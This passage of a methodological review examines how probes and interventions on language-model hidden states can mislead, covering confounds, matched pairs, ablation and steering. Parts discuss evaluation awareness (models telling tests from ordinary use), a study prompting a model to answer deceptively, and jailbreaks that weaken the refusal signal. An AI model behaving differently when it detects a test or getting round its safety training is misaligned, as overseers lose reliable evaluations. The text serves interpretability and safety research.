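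In four of six models, the states grouped more by set than by emotion, with scores of 0.108 to 0.133 for set and 0.038 to 0.044 for emotion. Emotion scored higher in the other two, but by no more than 0.025. The study suggests that instruction tuning reorganises the states around emotion. This fits the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but in Gemma the tuned model's states grouped by set and the untuned model's by emotion.

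The comparison puts emotion at a disadvantage, because the silhouette score uses only the nearest other group, and there are eight emotions but only two sets. Scoring two emotions at a time would be fairer. Despite the low scores, emotion probes trained on one set and tested on the other reached AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.96.

The psychologist also crossed emotion with topic within the second set. Grief, for example, appears in scenes about a death, a ruined career and the end of a relationship. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 48 tests showed significantly greater similarity between scenes with the same emotion. With only 12 scenes per emotion, however, the study's estimated chance of detecting most of the observed differences was only 20% to 40%.

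Crossing can also improve a probe's training data. Several studies have used probes to look for evaluation awareness, the ability of a model to tell a test from ordinary use. Tests are often multiple-choice questions and ordinary requests are conversational, so a probe may simply learn the format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained one probe on the usual contrast and another on a crossed set, using hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how often each probe classified prompts as tests:

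| Prompts | Usual training | Crossed training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions in test format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational lines from a benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests as written | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten in test format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and user requests, so length doesn't explain why the usual probe failed. When user requests were rewritten in an academic tone without the test format, the probe still classified almost none of them as tests, so it seems to have relied on layout.

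Devbunova concludes that the crossed probe learned to recognise the context, but its results on the conversational lines give reason to doubt this. These are opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations. They usually contain little to suggest a test, yet the probe classified all of them as tests. All the test prompts came from benchmarks and all the user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, so the probe may have learned to tell these sources apart. The crossed design did not remove this confound because source was not crossed with the label.

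### Matched pairs

A researcher can control for many confounds at once by writing each prompt in two matched versions that differ, as far as possible, only in the property of interest. Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, used this method to look in the hidden states for a sign that a question has no answer.

In a first comparison without matching, the hidden states grouped mainly by task form. Unanswerable questions were close to factual questions and far from mathematical ones. A silhouette score for the separation between answerable and unanswerable questions in such a mixture would depend heavily on how many mathematical questions each group contains.

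Du then wrote matched pairs in three forms and ran them through three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To measure how unusual a question was, Du took the cosine distance between its state and the average state of the answerable questions of the same form:

| Form | Pairs | Answerable | Unanswerable | p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 0.65–0.68 | 1.04–1.06 | below 0.0001 |
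| Facts | 10 | 0.30–0.33 | 0.36–0.41 | 0.36–0.57 |
| Python code | 30 | 0.82–0.89 | 1.17–1.23 | 0.008–0.155 |

The result for mathematics is clear in all three models, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.84. The AUROCs for facts, 0.66 to 0.71, are probably an artefact. Du compares each answerable question with an average of only ten questions that includes the question itself, which reduces its distance enough to matter. Shuffled labels gave a gap at least as large as the real one in 36% to 57% of runs.

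Du argues that the sample of facts was large enough, because ten pairs had been enough to detect the effect in mathematics. The mathematics result shows only that ten pairs can reveal an effect of that size, so there could still be a smaller effect for facts.

Even matched pairs can differ in more than the intended property. One of Du's pairs consists of a question about 17 multiplied by 19 and a question about 17 multiplied by the current number of moons of Jupiter. The second question is longer, has fewer digits and looks less like arithmetic. Du averaged the states over all tokens of the prompt, so such differences affect the result directly. In all three models, 19 of the 50 unanswerable mathematical questions were closer to the average factual question than to the average mathematical one. The gap was largest in layers 2 to 5, which is consistent with a difference in wording.

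Du acknowledges that unusual wording could explain part of the effect. A follow-up test could add pairs of answerable questions, such as "What is 17 times 19?" and "What is 17 times the number of days in a week?" If the second question were also far from the average, the distance would be measuring wording rather than answerability.

A researcher can also control for the text by keeping it the same and changing only the instruction. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave models the same stories with a question about either the topic or the emotion. They did the same with images, asking either whether there were people in the picture or how many there were. Across six models and six datasets, the states shifted towards grouping by whatever the question asked about.

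The stories and their labels are the same under both questions, so a confound in the stories can't by itself explain the change in the silhouette score. But asking about emotion also changes the answer. At the last token of the prompt, the model is about to write the first word of its answer, which may name an emotion. The higher score may therefore reflect separation between the upcoming answers.

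### Testing on new wording

Even a matched or crossed set uses particular wording that another researcher might have chosen differently. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much this choice matters for evaluation awareness. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. For each pair, Noël computed the difference between the mean hidden states and measured how well this direction separated a fixed set of 400 other prompts.

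Whether larger models appeared more or less aware of being tested depended on the wording of the prompts. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between this separation and the logarithm of model size was 0.94 with one wording for ordinary use, −0.02 with another and −0.82 with a third, all with the same wording for tests. A correlation from four models is usually unreliable, but Noël found similar trends for the same wording on separate halves of the 400 prompts. Of the 36 combinations, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one.

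Noël estimated how reliably the measurement distinguishes the four models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one wording, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts with the same wording would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

Noël studied directions and AUROC, but a silhouette score based on a single template could have the same weakness. A researcher can compute the score separately for several templates and report the range. The equivalent for a probe is to test it on a template absent from its training data.

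Rewording the training prompts doesn't remove a confound in the test prompts. In Noël's 400 test prompts, those labelled as tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while those labelled as ordinary use are real user requests. Even a direction built to contain no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial part of the scores published in earlier studies.

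## Does separation show that the model uses the distinction?

Suppose a study has ruled out the obvious confounds, and harmful and harmless prompts still lie apart in a model's hidden states. It is tempting to conclude that the model refuses harmful requests because of this difference. The argument has two steps:

1. The groups lie apart, so the model represents the category.
2. The model represents the category, so the category guides its output.

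Both steps depend on what "represents" means. In a weak sense, a hidden state represents harmfulness if someone can decode harmfulness from it. The first step is then fairly safe once the result has held up on new wording, and the second is more likely to fail. *Representation biases* adopts a stricter standard from neuroscience, under which changing the pattern of activity must also change behaviour in the expected way. That makes the second step true almost by definition, but separation can no longer establish the first, because measuring separation doesn't involve changing the activity. The argument only looks valid if "represents" has the weak meaning in the first step and the strict one in the second.

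### A perfectly decodable number with no effect

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a tiny network in which the second step fails. It takes three digits i, j and k and computes three hidden values:

i + j,  i + j + k,  k

The output layer multiplies the three hidden values by 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results, so the output is the second value, i + j + k. A probe for i + j can copy the first hidden value and be right on every input. Someone who found this probe might think the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third, as a person would.

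Geiger and colleagues propose testing hypotheses about how a network uses its hidden state with an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the hidden state for one input with the same part from another. In one example, the input (1, 2, 3) gives the hidden values 3, 6 and 3 and the output 6, while the input (4, 5, 6) gives a first hidden value of 9. If the network computed its output by adding the third input to the first hidden value, replacing the first 3 with this 9 would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. The output stays at 6, so the network does not compute it that way.

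A silhouette score would not show this. The score is 0.40 for two groups of states, those with i + j = 5 and those with i + j = 10, with one state in each group for each value of k from 0 to 9. Multiplying the weights that produce the first hidden value by 100 raises the score to 0.99 without changing any output.

The output does depend on i + j, which is part of the total, but not through the first hidden value. An intervention therefore tests whether the model uses a distinction at a particular place in the network, and the model can use it elsewhere.

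### Do trained networks keep information they don't need?

Geiger and colleagues chose their weights by hand, but trained networks can also contain information that is useless for their task, even though training might be expected to remove it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks of an older type than transformers to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, the main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on a network trained on this set could still tell past from present in other sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an ordinary set of the same size and 50% for guessing.

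Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, but they were still above chance and almost equal.

Ravichander and colleagues built an artificial task in which a network judged whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it with accuracy considerably above chance. Probes did worse on smaller networks, although those networks solved the task equally well. This suggests that a network retains unneeded information more easily when it has more capacity than the task requires, as a language model whose hidden states have thousands of coordinates probably does.

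Unlike these networks, a language model learns to predict every kind of text, so most properties of a prompt are useful for at least some of its predictions. The tense of a request, for example, probably affects some later word. But a researcher usually wants to know whether a category affects one particular output, such as a refusal.

### Removing what the probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by deleting information. They worked with BERT, an older language model with 768 coordinates per hidden state. If w is the direction of a linear probe, this formula removes it from a hidden state h:

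h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

Removing the directions that one probe uses rarely removes all information about a property, because a new probe can often find the same property along other directions. The researchers therefore trained another probe on what remained, removed its directions too, and repeated this until probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

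| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
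| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Before any removal, word-prediction accuracy was about 94%. Probes could find the starts and ends of phrases quite well, but deleting this information did not lower this accuracy. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was only about 0.09. Probes can therefore detect a property accurately even when removing it has no measurable effect, though six properties are too few to show that probe accuracy and importance are unrelated.

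Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points, but it left only 30 of the 768 dimensions, and removing random directions instead lowered accuracy by 82 points. The 5-point difference is weak evidence that the model uses grammatical relations. The evidence is much stronger for parts of speech, where the differences are 44 and 28 points.

The result for phrases also depends on the task. In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy started at 57.7%, and removing information about where phrases end lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the effect may also have been so small because BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers, before the point where they removed the information.

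### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer?

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Google, true and false statements and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". At layer 20, a probe direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split this direction into parts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a small number of directions, called features, from a large dictionary, which here had 16,384 entries. The researchers ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe, and separately by gradient, meaning how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 200 features in the two rankings had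 22 in common, which is more than the roughly 2.4 expected by chance but still a small overlap.

They then subtracted sets of 16 features from the hidden states and counted how many answers changed. They also measured how much the probe's reading changed relative to its original size.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Change in probe reading |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
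| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The model still gave a valid answer every time, so the removals had not simply broken it. Removing the features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's reading three times as far as removing the shared features, but changed only half as many answers. It also took away more of the hidden state (13.9% of its length, compared with 5.7%), so the size of the removal doesn't explain why fewer answers changed.

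Tiwari and colleagues describe the aligned features as mainly readouts with weak effects on behaviour, but these features changed far more answers than random ones did. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, features high only in the probe's ranking changed 8.5% of answers, and shared features changed 12.2%. The difference between readouts and causes therefore seems to be one of degree, at least in this model and layer.

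Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect the output. It is less clear that the model uses it as a signal of truth. In a run with 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The study's accuracy figures imply that 70 to 74 of the 86 were answers to true statements. This fits the idea that the features signal truth, but they might instead push every answer towards "True". Answers to true statements could still have changed more often in that case, because the model had been told to call those statements false and may already have been closer to doing so.

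### A distinction can matter and take up little room

A model can also use a distinction that gets a low separation score. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* trained a small network to answer two yes-or-no questions about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular entry was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new lists, and its output layer used one linear classification for each.

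In the last hidden layer, the answer to the easy question accounted for more than 50% of the variance, and the answer to the hard question accounted for about 5%. In the simple model of two equal groups, these shares correspond to silhouette scores of about 0.4 and 0.05. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the network had barely learned the hard distinction.

The researchers confirmed that the network used both distinctions. For each question, they took the difference between the average states for "yes" and "no" and added it to or subtracted it from the hidden states. Applying the easy question's difference could flip every answer to that question without changing any answer to the hard one. Applying the hard question's difference likewise flipped only the hard answers, except that an extremely large change also affected the easy ones. Flipping the hard answers took a much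 smaller change, which makes sense because the "yes" and "no" groups for that question are closer together.

Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. When the network learned the hard question first, the gap narrowed, but the answer to the easy question still took up more variance. Features that were rare in the training data also took up less. But in some image classifiers, shape took up more variance than colour even though it was harder to learn. So no fixed correction would turn a feature's share of the variance into a measure of its importance.

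*Representation biases* gives the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Every step of the calculation depends on the original numbers, but no simple probe could read them. Such calculations are slow, and there is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce them. The example shows only that a system can use information without representing it in a readable format.

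Interventions can still miss features that matter, because researchers often choose what to change by looking for clusters or directions with high variance. They may correctly confirm that a large feature matters but never test a small one that matters just as much.

### Three tests and how they mislead

Removing the information tests whether the output depends on it. If the output doesn't change, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may have the same information elsewhere. For example, if a later layer takes the larger of two copies of a signal, deleting one copy won't change the output unless the other is deleted too.

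Removing a direction can also change the output when the model doesn't use the distinction. Suppose harmless prompts have an average value of 45 along some direction and harmful prompts 55. The removal formula sets every state's value to 0, so it moves a typical state by 50 to erase a difference of 10. The output may change just because later layers have never received a value near 0 along that direction. Removing a random direction wouldn't reveal this problem, because it barely moves the state. In 4,096 dimensions, a state of length 100 typically has a component of only about 1.6 along a random direction. A better test sets every value to the average of 50 and compares the effect with that of random changes of the same size.

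**Swapping** replaces a hidden state with the state from a matched prompt. If the researcher swaps the whole state at one position, the model receives a vector that it actually produces for some prompt. But the swap also carries over everything else that differs between the two prompts, so the result is evidence about the distinction only to the extent that the prompts match in other respects. Late in the network, the state at the last token largely determines the next word, so swapping it will transfer the answer whether or not the model used the distinction to reach it.

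Swapping only the part along one direction is more specific, but it can create states that never normally occur. For example, suppose hidden states have two coordinates. The first is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, but the output would change if it weren't. The diagonal direction (1, 1) separates the groups perfectly. Giving a harmless state (−1, 0) the harmful value along this diagonal turns it into (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0, but this could be mistaken for evidence that the model uses harmfulness. Swapping the whole state would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

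**Steering** adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αv

If v is the difference between the group means, setting α = 1 moves the average harmless state to the average harmful one. With α = 10, the state is far outside the normal range, and the model may produce nonsense or refuse for unrelated reasons. Steering also shows only that the model can respond to a direction, which it may not rely on for ordinary prompts. Researchers can check a steering result by trying several values of α, confirming that the output is still coherent, and adding random vectors of the same length for comparison. A null result also needs enough examples, and the steering test on kinds of reasoning had too few, with at most 15 problems.

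Random directions are a fairly weak control, since many of them have almost no effect. A stricter control uses a direction that separates two other groups of prompts, such as two topics. If steering towards cookery produces as many refusals as steering towards harm, the effect isn't specific to harm.

The choice of output matters for all three tests. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues that used a probe to adjust a language model's states so that they indicated more clearly whether a verb should be singular or plural. The adjustment had little effect on the model's predictions in general but improved them on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement, so an average over all text would have hidden most of the effect.

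### Harmfulness or refusal?

When harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters, the hidden states may reflect whether a request is harmful or whether the model is about to refuse it. Harmfulness and refusal nearly always occur together on ordinary prompts, so the silhouette score can't show which one the hidden states reflect.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden states for these requests grouped by harmfulness. At the last token of the chat template, which comes slightly later, they grouped by whether the model refused. Separation between the same labelled prompts can therefore reflect different distinctions at two positions only a few tokens apart.

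*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* computes a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and compares it with the refusal direction. Adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama2 and Llama3 models refuse harmless requests. This result alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict more refusals.

They therefore asked the model, after each instruction, whether the request could cause harm, and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". If a direction represents harmfulness, adding it to a harmless request should produce "Certainly". If it only makes the model more likely to refuse, the answer should stay "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

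The result for the refusal direction is the weaker of the two. "No" is a word of refusal, so the direction may have kept the answer at "No" by promoting such words, whether or not it changed the model's assessment of the request. This objection doesn't apply to the harmfulness direction, which led to refusal in one task and an affirmative answer in the other. Each was the right response to a harmful request in its task, and a direction that simply promoted certain words would have trouble producing both.

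A verbal answer is only one kind of output, and the TACIT probes showed that a model's answers can leave out information that its hidden states contain. But unlike many steering studies, the experiment uses each direction as a control for the other. Both directions are known to affect the model, so this is a stricter comparison than one with random vectors.

Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, reduce the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place. Detectors built on the two directions would therefore give different warnings about such a prompt.

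### How much should separation count?

Separation doesn't prove use, but it can still be evidence for it. How strong the evidence is depends on how much likelier the score is if the model uses the distinction than if it doesn't:

odds of use after the score = odds before × P(score if used) / P(score if not used)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model uses a distinction, then finds a score of 0.2 for prompts from two different datasets. If 90% of used distinctions would score this high, but so would 60% of unused ones because the datasets differ in so many ways, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the probability of use rises to 60%. Matched prompts in several wordings would make a high score less likely for unused distinctions. If 60% of used distinctions and only 15% of unused ones would score as high with these prompts, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the probability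 rises from 50% to 80%.

Growth in separation during training is also evidence of use, because the text alone can't explain it. The growing separation between harmful prompts and their harmless copies in Olmo 3 is therefore better evidence than any separation already present in the untrained model. But training can also leave useless information in place, as it did in the networks that learned about the letter c, so growth should only moderately raise the odds that the model uses the distinction.

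Predicting individual outputs is often more convincing. If the harmful prompts that a model answers are the ones whose states lie closest to the harmless group, the states carry information about behaviour that the category label doesn't. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, which found that a model's predictions were more consistent with properties that were easier to extract. This seems to conflict with the near-zero correlation in the BERT experiment, though the two studies measured extraction and use in different ways. The prediction should come from a state well before the output, because the state just before the first word of a refusal is likely to reflect the refusal itself, whatever caused it.

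Multiplying the ratios from all these findings as if they were independent would be a mistake. If weapons appear in most of the harmful prompts, a model that responds only to weapons could produce separation that grows with training, survives rewording and predicts refusals, so multiplying would count the same confound three times. An intervention can add a different kind of evidence, because changing a distinction the model doesn't use should rarely affect the output more than a well-matched control does.

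The same calculation shows why a low score is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use a distinction. In thousands of dimensions, most distinctions score near zero whether or not the model uses them. If 85% of used distinctions and 95% of unused ones score below 0.05, a score in that range lowers a 50% prior probability of use only to 47%.
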